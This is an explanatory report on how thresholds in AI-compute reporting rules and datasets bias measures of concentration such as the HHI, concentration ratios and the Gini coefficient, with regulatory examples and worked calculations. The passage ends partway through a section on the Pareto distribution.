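# Selection bias in measuring the concentration of AI compute from reports with a size threshold

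## What a list of large compute holders can and cannot show

AI compute is the stock of specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Most public information about who holds it comes from lists that leave out small holdings, either because a regulator requires reports only above some size or because a research group tracks only the largest companies. An analyst who calculates market shares from such a list correctly measures each holder's share of the listed compute, which can differ noticeably from its share of the market. Selection bias is the part of this difference caused by how holdings get onto the list.

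### AI compute and who holds it

Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the inputs to AI, gives a workable definition of compute in its newsletter article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It defines a company's compute as the AI chips that the company has access to and that are running in data centers, weighted by how powerful they are. For the largest developers, these are mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

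Chips are weighted by performance because a plain count would treat a chip from 2020 and one from 2026 as equal. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 GPU. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset of estimated holdings, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. These figures are based on manufacturers' specifications, and the work a fleet does in practice may differ.

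People measure the concentration of compute for at least three reasons, one of which is competition. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the concentration of each input to AI, draws on an older economic argument about bottlenecks, that a firm that controls an input its rivals need can deny it to them. Akimitsu also notes that the UK's competition authority treated compute as a barrier to entry in its 2023 review of AI models, and that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied how partnerships between cloud companies and model developers affect access to compute.

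Concentration also matters for governance. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whom Akimitsu cites, argue that compute is unusually governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is extremely concentrated. A rule that binds a few companies covers most AI activity if those companies hold most of the compute, but it covers much less than regulators expect if a third of the compute belongs to companies nobody has listed.

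The remaining reason is forecasting, especially of who will be able to train the most capable models. Frontier developers are those that train such models now. In this report, the term refers to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), unless stated otherwise. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with a million H100e could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time.

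Some of these purposes need different lists, because the company that owns chips is often not the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only part of Google's large fleet; the rest serves Google's other products and outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI therefore keeps two datasets. *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, while *AI Chip Users* (2026) attributes them to the developer that uses them.

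"Holder" here means whichever company a list attributes the compute to, so the reader has to know whether the list is of owners or users. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center of about 300,000 H100e. A list of owners attributes that compute to SpaceXAI, and a list of users attributes it to Anthropic. Both are defensible, but an analyst who takes SpaceXAI's figure from an owners' list and Anthropic's from a users' list will count the same 300,000 H100e twice. Even ownership can be unclear. Epoch AI assigns it informally, without strict legal or financial criteria, and some of the data centers it assigns to one company have joint owners.

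### Measures of concentration

Take a market with three holders, whose shares are 50, 30 and 20%.

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio (CR), the combined share of the largest few holders. Here CR1 is 50%, CR2 is 80% and CR3 is necessarily 100%. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the leading holders divide their combined share. A CR2 of 80% could mean two holders with 40% each, or one with 79% and one with 1%.

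The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes in every holder. Written with shares as fractions,

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

With shares in percent, the index for the example is 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. It reaches 10,000 when one holder has everything and approaches zero when many small holders split the market evenly. Large holders dominate the index because the shares are squared. A holder with 10% adds 100 points, while ten holders with 1% each add 10 points in total.

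An HHI is easier to interpret when converted to the effective number of holders, which is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same HHI. This number is 10,000 divided by the HHI. In the example, the HHI of 3,800 gives about 2.6, so the market has three holders but is as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal holders.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the holders on the list. It is the average difference in size between pairs of holders, divided by twice the mean size. The average counts each pair in both orders and includes each holder paired with itself. In the example, the average difference is 13.3 percentage points and the mean share is 33.3%, so the Gini is 13.3 / 66.7 = 0.20. A Gini of 0 means that all holders are the same size, and a value near 1 means that one holder among many has nearly everything.

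The Gini and the HHI can move in opposite directions, which is easy to forget when both go under the name of "concentration". Suppose that the holder with 20% breaks up into twenty holders with 1% each:

| Measure | Shares 50, 30, 20% | Shares 50, 30% and twenty of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| CR2 | 80% | 80% |
| CR3 | 100% | 81% |
| HHI | 3,800 | 3,420 |
| Effective number of equal holders | 2.6 | 2.9 |
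| Gini coefficient | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The market has become slightly less concentrated by the HHI but far more unequal by the Gini. The Gini is zero whether there are two equal holders or two hundred. It also depends heavily on small holders, which is a problem for a list that leaves them out.

### The 1,800 line

The usual standard for whether an HHI is high comes from American merger law. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the FTC issued jointly in 2023 calls a market "highly concentrated" when its HHI is above 1,800. The agencies call a market with an HHI from 1,000 to 1,800 "moderately concentrated". Five firms of equal size give an HHI of 2,000 and six give 1,667, so the 1,800 threshold falls between them.

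The threshold is a convention, which the agencies first set at 1,800 in 1982, raised to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. They say the original thresholds better reflect the law and the risks to competition, and they refer to experience and evidence since 2010 but don't present it alongside the number. In February 2025, after the change of administration, *US FTC, DOJ will continue to use 2023 merger guidelines in investigations* (Fortes, 2025) reported that both agencies would keep applying the guidelines.

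The agencies set the 1,800 threshold for judging mergers in product markets. Under this test, a merger is presumptively unlawful only when it leaves the market's HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, and the companies can still rebut the presumption. The index uses shares of products in a "relevant market", whose boundary depends on what customers could switch to.

Compute fits this poorly because much of it is not for sale, since owners such as Google and Meta run their own products on it. The H100e also puts different kinds of chips on one scale, though a customer may not be able to substitute one kind for another. The Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration*, another part of the guidelines, allows shares based on capacity, but for homogeneous goods, where a firm's weight in the market comes mainly from its ability to expand output quickly.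 Those conditions might hold for cloud rental of a single type of chip, but it would be hard to argue that they hold for all the AI chips in the world.

An HHI of 1,800 can still serve as a reference point. Akimitsu uses it that way for subjects ranging from cloud services to gallium refining, where the "holders" are countries. But an HHI of 1,900 for compute does not mean that an American court would find the market highly concentrated, nor does an HHI of 1,700 show that competition is healthy.

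### Thresholds and what lies below them

The threshold, t, is the size below which a holding need not be reported or is left out of a dataset, and τ is that threshold as a share of the whole market. If t is 100,000 H100e and the market totals 10 million H100e, τ is 1%. Some rules apply the threshold to a single data center or cluster of chips instead of to a company's total holdings.

A truncated list omits holdings below t entirely, so it cannot show how many there are or what they add up to. A censored list gives their number but not their sizes. Censored data are more useful because the number of holdings below t puts a ceiling on their total, which a truncated list does not provide. If a regulator discloses that 40 companies fell below a threshold of 100,000 H100e, those companies together hold less than 4 million H100e.

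Some datasets fit neither term exactly. Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of the world's compute to a group called "Other", for which it has a combined estimate but no list of members. This is roughly the reverse of censoring, since the total is known but not the number of holders. Akimitsu has the same problem in data on other inputs, and handles it by including the unnamed remainder in the market total but adding nothing for it to the sum of squared shares. The resulting HHI is a lower bound, exact only if the remainder consists of very many tiny holders.

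Coverage, c, is the share of all compute in the market that the reports capture. Calculating it requires an estimate of the market's total compute, T, from another source, such as chipmakers' sales. If the three holders in the example report 8 million H100e between them and T is 10 million, then c is 80%, and the holder with half of the reported compute has 40% of the market.

T also has errors. Epoch AI bases its totals largely on chipmakers' revenue, which chipmakers may record when a server assembler takes delivery, weeks or months before the chips are used. Epoch AI's headline figures leave out the sellers' unsold inventory, and its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips.

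### Three kinds of error

Shares computed from a list of large holders can go wrong in three ways, and they need different remedies.

Small holders can be missing because the rule leaves them out. This is selection bias, because whether a holding is recorded depends on its size, which is the quantity being measured. Unlike a random sample, which would miss holders of all sizes, a threshold removes only the smallest holdings, so even perfect compliance with the rule would not reduce the error.

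Large holders can also be missing from the list, or it may record only part of what they have. A company may fail to report or may spread its chips over several sites that are each below a threshold, or the researchers may not have covered it yet. Epoch AI says that its first set of users includes only the largest US-based developers, and that this reflects the progress of its research, not its priorities. The leading Chinese laboratories belong in principle to the group it wants to track. These errors can make measured concentration too high or too low. If the 30% holder is missing from the three-holder market, the other two appear to have 71% and 29%, and the HHI rises from 3,800 to about 5,900. If the list instead records only half of what the largest holder has, the HHI falls to about 3,400 and the second-largest holder appears to be the largest.

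The third error is choosing the wrong market, which can make the shares misleading even when every entry on the list is correct. Shares of the compute that frontier developers use, of all AI compute and of the compute in one country are different quantities. A share also depends on when chips start to count. By Epoch AI's estimate, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million of these were running by then, and if they take six, about 12 million. A developer with 2 million H100e in operation would have 10% of the market on the sales figure, 12.5% on the three-month assumption and nearly 17% on the six-month one. The merger guidelines also warn that a market drawn too broadly can understate how much a firm matters.

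An analyst estimating concentration from such a list first establishes what the threshold applies to and whether the list attributes compute to owners or users. The analyst can then work out the direction of the bias from the missing small holders and correct for it, using an outside total if there is one. The large holders need a separate check, because correcting for small holders won't restore a company that should have been at the top of the list. Comparisons between years come after these checks, since a change in the reporting rule or the chips can look like a change in the market. Finally, the analyst reports the estimate with its range and the definition of the market it applies to.

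## Check what the reporting rule or dataset counts

Two lists with the same threshold can leave out very different companies. Suppose a regulator requires reports above 100,000 H100e, and a company has 400,000 H100e spread evenly over ten data centers. If the threshold applies to a company's total, this company reports everything. If it applies to each data center, the company reports nothing, while a rival with 120,000 H100e in one data center appears on the list as a large holder. An analyst has to check the rule or the dataset's documentation for what the threshold applies to before using the numbers.

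### What to look up

It helps to check first who has to report, because a single chip can have an owner, a company that operates the building, a cloud company that rents the chip out and a developer that runs its models on it. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Microsoft gets some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers. The list will cover only owners if only they have to report, and it can include the same chips twice if several of these companies do.

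The threshold may apply to a holder's total compute, a cluster of connected chips, a site, an AI model or a company's revenue. Only a threshold on total compute guarantees that every holder missing from a complete list has little compute.

The treatment of affiliates also matters, because large companies hold assets through subsidiaries and joint ventures. If each legal entity counts separately, a group with three subsidiaries of 80,000 H100e each stays below a threshold of 100,000, even though it holds 240,000 H100e in total. A rule that adds affiliates together would include the group.

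A register can cover compute based on the owner's home country or the chips' location, and combining registers that use different tests can count some data centers twice and miss others. Suppose one country registers its own companies' holdings anywhere in the world, and another registers every data center on its soil. Both registers would include a data center in the second country owned by a company from the first, but neither would include one that a company from a third country builds in a fourth.

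It also matters whether reports give the stock of chips at some date or only purchases since the last report, and whether they include plans. Many regulators keep such reports confidential, so even under a good rule, an outside analyst may get only a combined total or a count of reporting companies, or nothing.

### The US proposal of September 2024

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have given it reports on large computing clusters. The announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes the intended respondents as the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers.

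The full text in the Federal Register (2024) has two triggers. One is a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The other, which matters more for holdings, is a cluster that meets both of these conditions:

- its machines are "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s";
- its theoretical maximum is above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, without sparsity.

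"Transitively" means that if machine A has such a link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C have no direct link. The threshold therefore applies to each group of connected machines, which may be only part of a site or, if fast links run between sites, perhaps span several. The proposal does not define "data center networking", so it is unclear whether a long-distance link would count. A company with ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100s would not have had to report any of them.

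The rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", which includes American citizens and permanent residents, people located in the United States, and entities organized under American law, including their foreign branches. It therefore covered a cluster in Norway that an American company owned directly. But on a plain reading, it did not apply to a subsidiary organized under Norwegian law, which is a separate foreign entity. The rule had no clause that added together the holdings of affiliated companies.

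Companies would have notified BIS of their activities every quarter, including any planned for the following six months. A notice due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15. After its first report, a company would have reported additions, updates and changes, or affirmed that it had none, and it could have stopped reporting after seven quarters without activity. An analyst with access to these notices would have had to add them up to get the stock of compute, and separate planned clusters from existing ones.

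The executive order behind the proposal called for the location and total computing power of each cluster, and the preamble repeats this. But the topics that the proposed regulation lists for BIS's follow-up questions cover only the training, weights, safety tests and related risks of models. BIS could also have asked about other topics, so it would probably have obtained the sizes of clusters, but the regulation did not guarantee this.

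BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds at the time. That count combines the model and cluster triggers, so fewer companies may have had a large enough cluster. BIS already had some information from a mandatory January 2024 survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models. The public would have seen little of the information from either the survey or the rule, because the Defense Production Act, on which the rule rested, bars publication unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense.

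### The threshold in H100s

The number of chips behind 10²⁰ operations per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 has a theoretical maximum of about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, where "dense" means without sparsity. This gives

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s.

The H100 is half as fast at 16-bit, so the threshold becomes about 101,000 H100s. Figures for a real cluster are consistent with this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s, at 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit, or 10¹⁵ per chip. At that rate, half of Colossus, or 100,000 chips, would have been right at the threshold.

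The proposal does not specify which precision applies. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest the 8-bit figure, which is higher. The words "for AI training" could support the 16-bit figure because, as Pilz and colleagues note, training in those years was only partly moving to 8-bit. The 8-bit reading seems more natural, but a company with 70,000 H100s in one cluster could have argued from the 16-bit figure that it did not have to report.

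Two technical conventions also affect the figure. Sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, doubles the H100's advertised speed, so a rule that included it would have put the threshold at about 25,000 H100s. The proposal also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chipmakers do. The H100e ratio converts the threshold to other chips. For example, about 22,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips would reach the 8-bit threshold.

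The threshold of 50,500 H100e is about 0.25% of the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Using this as τ for a company's total would be a mistake, because it applies to one cluster and a company can own many. The threshold was high for clusters, since the proposal would have covered only those at least a quarter the size of Colossus, the largest known system in March 2025, or half its size on the 16-bit reading.

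### What became of the proposal

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required the reporting. Three days later, he issued another order (reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack) directing senior advisers to review all regulations and other actions taken under the revoked order.

The proposal has so far produced no register. As far as the public docket shows, it never became a final rule. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a third-party listing, contains only the 2024 proposal, with no final rule or notice of withdrawal, so the proposal may still be formally pending. That makes little practical difference, since the order that required it is no longer in effect. But BIS also cited the Defense Production Act as authority, and that law remains, so a later administration could try again without a new one.

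### Rules about models and developers

Most AI laws with a compute threshold apply it to training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the provider to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are also aimed at developers of advanced models. Such laws can produce lists of models and developers, but not data on who holds how many chips.

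Training compute is weak evidence of how much compute a company holds. A cluster at the 10²⁰ threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum, and about a month at 40% of the maximum. A developer could cross the EU's threshold, also in about a month, with a tenth of the chips, about 5,000 H100s, and could rent them for only that month. A cloud company with a million H100e that trains no large model of its own would not appear in a count based on training compute.

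### Rules that come closer to recording holdings

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive also requires operators to report each year on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, and a European database makes the results public in aggregate. This threshold is low, corresponding to only a few hundred H100s. According to Pilz and colleagues, Colossus required about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

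The threshold measures power, and a data center full of ordinary web servers can draw as much power as one full of AI chips. The reports do not include the number and type of AI chips. In a colocation center, where tenants install their own machines, the operator that files the report may own none of them. The data could help to check the upper limit on a country's AI compute, but they won't show each company's share of it.

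In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on foreign access to American chips. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries, including China. "Significant" means access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data center or across linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary elsewhere.

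TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits, because its speed halves when the length doubles, so TPP avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 proposal. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch.

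That threshold is far lower than 50,500, but crossing it triggers a license requirement and doesn't create a general register. Exporters have to keep records of the checks that foreign data centers make on their customers, but those records stay in company files unless BIS asks for them.

Another part of the rule does involve regular reporting. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States if certain reporting requirements are met. The company that exports or transfers the chips files the reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The reports cover only shipments to American companies in those five countries, so even an analyst with full access could learn something only about additions to those companies'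 fleets there since November 2026.

Malaysia's plan, which Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported in November, comes closer to a register. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, but only GPUs that fall under US export controls. This would presumably leave out chips such as Huawei's. The government expects to introduce a separate data center bill in 2027.

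The Malaysian case also shows how hard it is to identify users through operators. The trade ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that colocation operators may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

As of late 2026, none of these rules gives the public a list of how much AI compute each company holds, so analysts have to rely on datasets that researchers and companies compile for other reasons.

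### Public datasets

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Each entry is a system on one contiguous campus. A system qualifies if, when it first became operational, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. When Colossus was the leader, the threshold was about 2,000 H100s. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with less than a fiftieth of Colossus's performance, so the threshold was below 40 H100s. A system too small to qualify in 2025 could easily have qualified a few years earlier.

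The threshold is not the main reason systems are missing, though. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they capture only 10 to 20% of the capacity that meets their definition. They relied on company announcements, existing lists and web searches, so a system had to be publicly known as well as large to be included. Their coverage of Google's TPUs is limited because Google publishes little about where it deploys them. A correction that assumes only small systems are missing would be badly wrong for this dataset.

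*AI Chip Owners* starts instead from Epoch AI's estimate of all chips sold and allocates them to owners using chipmakers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It has no formal size threshold. Its "Other" group contains unnamed owners, including smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses with their own chips and research laboratories.

The "Other" category includes CoreWeave, a cloud company with 850 megawatts of active data center capacity. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave probably owned more compute at the end of 2025 than xAI, which has its own entry. No single value of t separates the named companies from the unnamed ones. The list also combines all companies based in mainland China into one category, and treating that category as one holder would inflate the HHI.

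Epoch AI's other two lists have different limits. *AI Chip Users* does not yet include the Chinese laboratories. The Frontier AI Data Centers hub records individual large sites and their locations, but the sites it lists account for a minority of the world's AI compute. Adding up a company's listed sites gives a minimum for its holdings, since it may have unlisted ones.

The Top500 list ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. Its effective threshold is the speed of the 500th system on a benchmark that uses 64-bit arithmetic, which reflects scientific computing better than AI. Entry is also voluntary, so a company that sees no benefit in publishing the speed of its largest cluster can leave it out. Pilz and colleagues give voluntary entry as one reason the list cannot support reliable analysis of AI trends.

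Company accounts are useful because companies have to publish them. American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, and to treat customers under common control as one, but the company doesn't have to name the customer. For a large supplier, the 10% threshold can be very high in dollars. A chipmaker with $200 billion in annual revenue has a threshold of $20 billion, enough to buy over half a million chips at Colossus's hardware cost of about $35,000 per chip. The customer in the accounts may also be a company that assembles servers, in which case the chips are sold once or twice more before they reach their eventual owner.

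Of the sources in the table, only the lists of chip owners and chip users try to measure a holder's total compute.

| Source | Unit | Threshold | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 (never final) | Connected cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second: about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit, 101,000 at 16-bit | Smaller clusters, whatever their owner's total; most foreign holders |
| EU, California, New York and Illinois AI laws | Model or developer | Training compute, in some cases also revenue | Holdings of any size |
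| EU data center reporting | Site | 500 kilowatts of installed equipment | Number and type of AI chips; tenants |
| US export rule of 2026 | Compute supplied to certain foreign customers | 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s | Compute for everyone else |
| Malaysia's planned disclosure | Data center | Only chips under US export controls | Other chips; many end users |
| Pilz and colleagues | System on one campus | 1% of the leading system's performance | Smaller systems and the many that are not publicly known |
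| Epoch AI, chip owners | Company | None stated; some large owners named | Individual owners within "Other" and China; renters |
| Epoch AI, chip users | Developer | Largest US-based developers | Chinese and smaller developers |
| Epoch AI, data centers | Site | Large sites | Most of the world's AI compute |
| Top500 | Supercomputer | Speed of the 500th system | Systems that owners do not submit |
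| Suppliers' accounts | Customer | 10% of the supplier's revenue | Smaller customers; owners who buy through assemblers |

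## Work out which way the missing holders push the estimate

If a list's only fault is that it leaves out small holders, concentration ratios and the HHI calculated from it will overstate how concentrated the market is, whatever the number and sizes of the missing holders. The Gini coefficient can be too high or too low, though leaving out small holders often lowers it.

These results hold only if the threshold applies to each holder's total compute, every holder below it is missing, and every other holder reports its full amount. They don't apply when the threshold is on single clusters, because that can leave out large holders.

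### Shares and concentration ratios

A holder with x units of compute in a market of T units has a true share of x/T. An analyst who has only the list divides x by the listed total, which is c × T, so

observed share = true share ÷ c.

At a coverage of 80%, every listed share is 25% too high, so a holder with 20% of the market appears to have 25%. The error is proportionally the same for everyone on the list, so the order of the holders and the ratio between any two of them stay correct even if the coverage is unknown.

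A concentration ratio is a sum of shares, so it is also too high by a factor of 1/c, as long as the largest holders it counts are all on the list. In percentage points, the error is bigger for broader ratios. At 80% coverage, a CR1 of 20% becomes 25%, while a CR5 of 70% becomes 87.5%. If the list has fewer names than the ratio counts, the observed ratio is 100%, which is still too high, but not by a factor of 1/c.

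### The HHI

The algebra is simpler with the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.18 corresponds to 1,800. Each observed share is the true share divided by c, so each squared share on the list is too large by a factor of 1/c². Multiplying the observed HHI by c² undoes this, and adding the missing holders' own squared shares completes the market:

true HHI = c² × observed HHI + M,

where M is the sum of the missing holders' squared shares. The two terms pull in opposite directions. Multiplying by c² lowers the estimate and adding M raises it, so it isn't obvious that the observed HHI must be too high. The proof compares both groups of holders with the threshold τ, expressed as a share of the market:

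1. Every missing holder has a share below τ, so its squared share is less than τ times its share. The missing shares add up to 1 − c, which means that M is less than τ(1 − c).
2. Every listed holder has a share of at least τ, so its squared share is at least τ times its share. The listed shares add up to c, so their squares add up to at least τc. Dividing by c² gives an observed HHI of at least τ/c. In other words, τ is at most c × observed HHI.
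3. Putting this limit on τ into the first step makes M less than c(1 − c) × observed HHI. The true HHI is then less than c² × observed HHI + c(1 − c) × observed HHI, which simplifies to c × observed HHI.

Whenever a holder is missing, c is below 1, so the true HHI is lower than the observed one. The proof also shows that the observed HHI is more than 1/c times the true HHI and, because M can't be negative, at most 1/c² times the true HHI.

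| Coverage (c) | Inflation of shares and CR (1/c) | Approximate inflation of HHI (1/c²) | Range in which a true HHI of 1,500 would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1,580 to 1,660 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1,670 to 1,850 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1,880 to 2,340 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3,000 to 6,000 |

A market with a true HHI of 1,500 could appear to be above the 1,800 cutoff if a tenth of its compute were missing from the reports, and certainly would if a fifth were missing.

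The HHI is inflated by a factor of about 1/c² when the missing holders are tiny, because M is then negligible, and by about 1/c when all holders are about the size of the threshold. For example, if ten holders have roughly 10% each, with five just above the threshold and five just below, the true HHI is about 1,000 and the HHI of the five listed holders is about 2,000. Coverage is 50%, so the 1/c² approximation would give a fourfold increase, but the HHI only doubles.

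*Market Definition* (Koh, 2024), a study of how the choice of firms to include affects measures of concentration, gives an example that falls between these extremes. Koh, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, takes eight firms with sales of 15, 15, 10, 10, 10, 9, 6 and 3. Excluding the last three has the same effect as a threshold of 10. The HHI rises from about 1,440 to 2,083, a factor of 1.45. Coverage is 77%, so 1/c is 1.30 and 1/c² is 1.69. The 1/c² approximation overshoots here because the excluded firms are not much smaller than the rest and contribute about 207 points to the true HHI.

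For compute, the approximation should usually be better than this. With a threshold of 100,000 H100e in a market of 20 million, τ is 0.5%. Even if the missing holders have a fifth of the market, M is below 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 10 points on the usual scale. Nearly all of the error comes from leaving the small holders out of the market total, rather than from ignoring their squared shares. An analyst who knows the total can therefore remove most of the error without data on individual small holders, and can put bounds on the rest.

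The error can be large in a real market. Akimitsu reports an HHI of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure, using revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity, and a combined share of 63% for the three largest companies. An analyst with data on only those three would calculate an HHI between 3,333, the minimum for three holders, and about 3,550, which is 1,410 divided by 0.63², and would place the market far above the 1,800 line instead of well below it.

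The amount of missing compute affects the estimate more than the number of missing holders. Koh tests the effect of a merger using data on grocery chains in Washington State. Leaving out natural-food stores or limited-assortment discounters raised the post-merger HHI only slightly from 1,576, while leaving out wholesale clubs raised it above 1,800. There were about as many natural-food stores as clubs, but Costco, the largest club chain, alone had 12.5% of grocery revenue.

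A list can overstate the HHI even when a missing holder is large. If one holder is missing and h is the HHI of those on the list, on the 0 to 1 scale, the list overstates the HHI as long as the missing holder's share of the full market is below 2h/(1 + h). For an observed HHI of 2,500 (h = 0.25), this limit is 40%. Above the limit, the list understates the HHI. Koh gives the extreme case of two firms with 1 unit each and a third with 98, where dropping the third lowers the HHI from about 9,600 to 5,000.

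### An invented market of 25 holders

Suppose five companies hold 300, 200, 150, 100 and 50 units of compute and twenty others hold 10 each. The market total is 1,000. A rule requires every company with at least 40 units to report, so the five large companies report 800 units and the other twenty report nothing. Coverage is 80% and τ is 4%.

| Measure | All 25 holders | The five on the list |
|---|---|---|
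| Total | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of the largest | 30% | 37.5% |
| CR3 | 65% | 81% |
| HHI | 1,670 | 2,578 |
| Effective number of equal holders | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The largest three hold 650 units, which is 65% of 1,000 but 81% of 800. The HHI is too high by a factor of 1.54, between the limits of 1.25 and 1.56 the proof gives for this coverage. An analyst who relied on the list would place the market well above the 1,800 line when it is below it.

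Restoring the missing 200 units to the total, without adding any squared shares, lowers the HHI by 928 points, from 2,578 to 1,650. Akimitsu's treatment of an unnamed remainder would give the same figure. The squared shares of the twenty missing companies then add 1 point each, or 20 in all, for a true HHI of 1,670. Almost all of the bias in this market therefore comes from the understated total.

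If the twenty small companies were subsidiaries of one group, the group would have 200 units, as many as the second-largest company. The list would still omit this group, one of the three largest holders, if the rule treated each subsidiary as a separate holder. The true HHI would be 2,050 and the true CR3 70%, so the list would still overstate both, but by less.

### Why the Gini coefficient falls

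The five reports overstate the HHI by more than half but understate the Gini coefficient, giving 0.30 instead of 0.65. An analyst could cite them as evidence of high concentration or of fairly mild inequality.

In the full market, the average difference between pairs of holders is about 52 units and the mean size is 40, so the Gini is 52 / (2 × 40) = 0.65. Among the five listed companies, the average difference is 96 units and the mean is 160, so the Gini is 96 / (2 × 160) = 0.30. The Gini is lower among the listed companies because their mean is four times as large, while their average difference is less than twice as large.

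Most of the inequality in the full market is between the five large companies and the twenty small ones. The 100 pairs that match a large company with a small one account for 93% of the total difference in size, summed over all pairs. Removing the small companies removes all of these pairs. Only the five large companies are left to compare, and the largest has only six times as much compute as the smallest.

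The HHI also reflects inequality, but it depends on the number of holders as well. On the 0 to 1 scale,

HHI = (1 + V) / N,

where N is the number of holders and V is the variance of their sizes divided by the square of the mean. V falls from 3.18 to 0.29 in the example, so by this measure too the listed companies are much more equal than the full market. But N falls from 25 to 5. The numerator shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 and the denominator by a factor of 5, so the HHI rises.

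Part of the fall in the Gini comes from the formula. With the definition used here, the coefficient can't exceed 1 − 1/N, which is 0.96 for 25 holders and 0.80 for five. A common adjustment multiplies it by N/(N − 1), so that it reaches 1 when one holder has everything. *Gini-stable Lorenz curves and their relation to the generalised Pareto distribution* (Bertoli-Barsotti, Gagolewski and colleagues, 2023) uses this version. The adjusted Gini is 0.675 for the full market and 0.375 for the list, so the adjustment closes only a small part of the gap.

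Leaving out the smallest companies can also raise the Gini. Suppose one company holds 1,000 units, ten hold 11 each and ten hold 9 each. A reporting threshold of 10 units excludes the ten smallest, and the Gini rises slightly, from 0.79 to 0.81. The excluded companies were nearly the same size as ten of those that stayed, so removing them took away many pairs of similar companies that had kept the Gini down. Working out the direction of the bias therefore requires some knowledge of how sizes are distributed.

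### The Pareto distribution

One distribution keeps the same Gini at any threshold. In a Pareto distribution with smallest size m, the proportion of holders larger than x is (m/x)^α. The exponent α describes how quickly large holders become rare, and a lower α means more very large holders. Its Gini coefficient is

G = 1 / (2α − 1), for α greater than 1,

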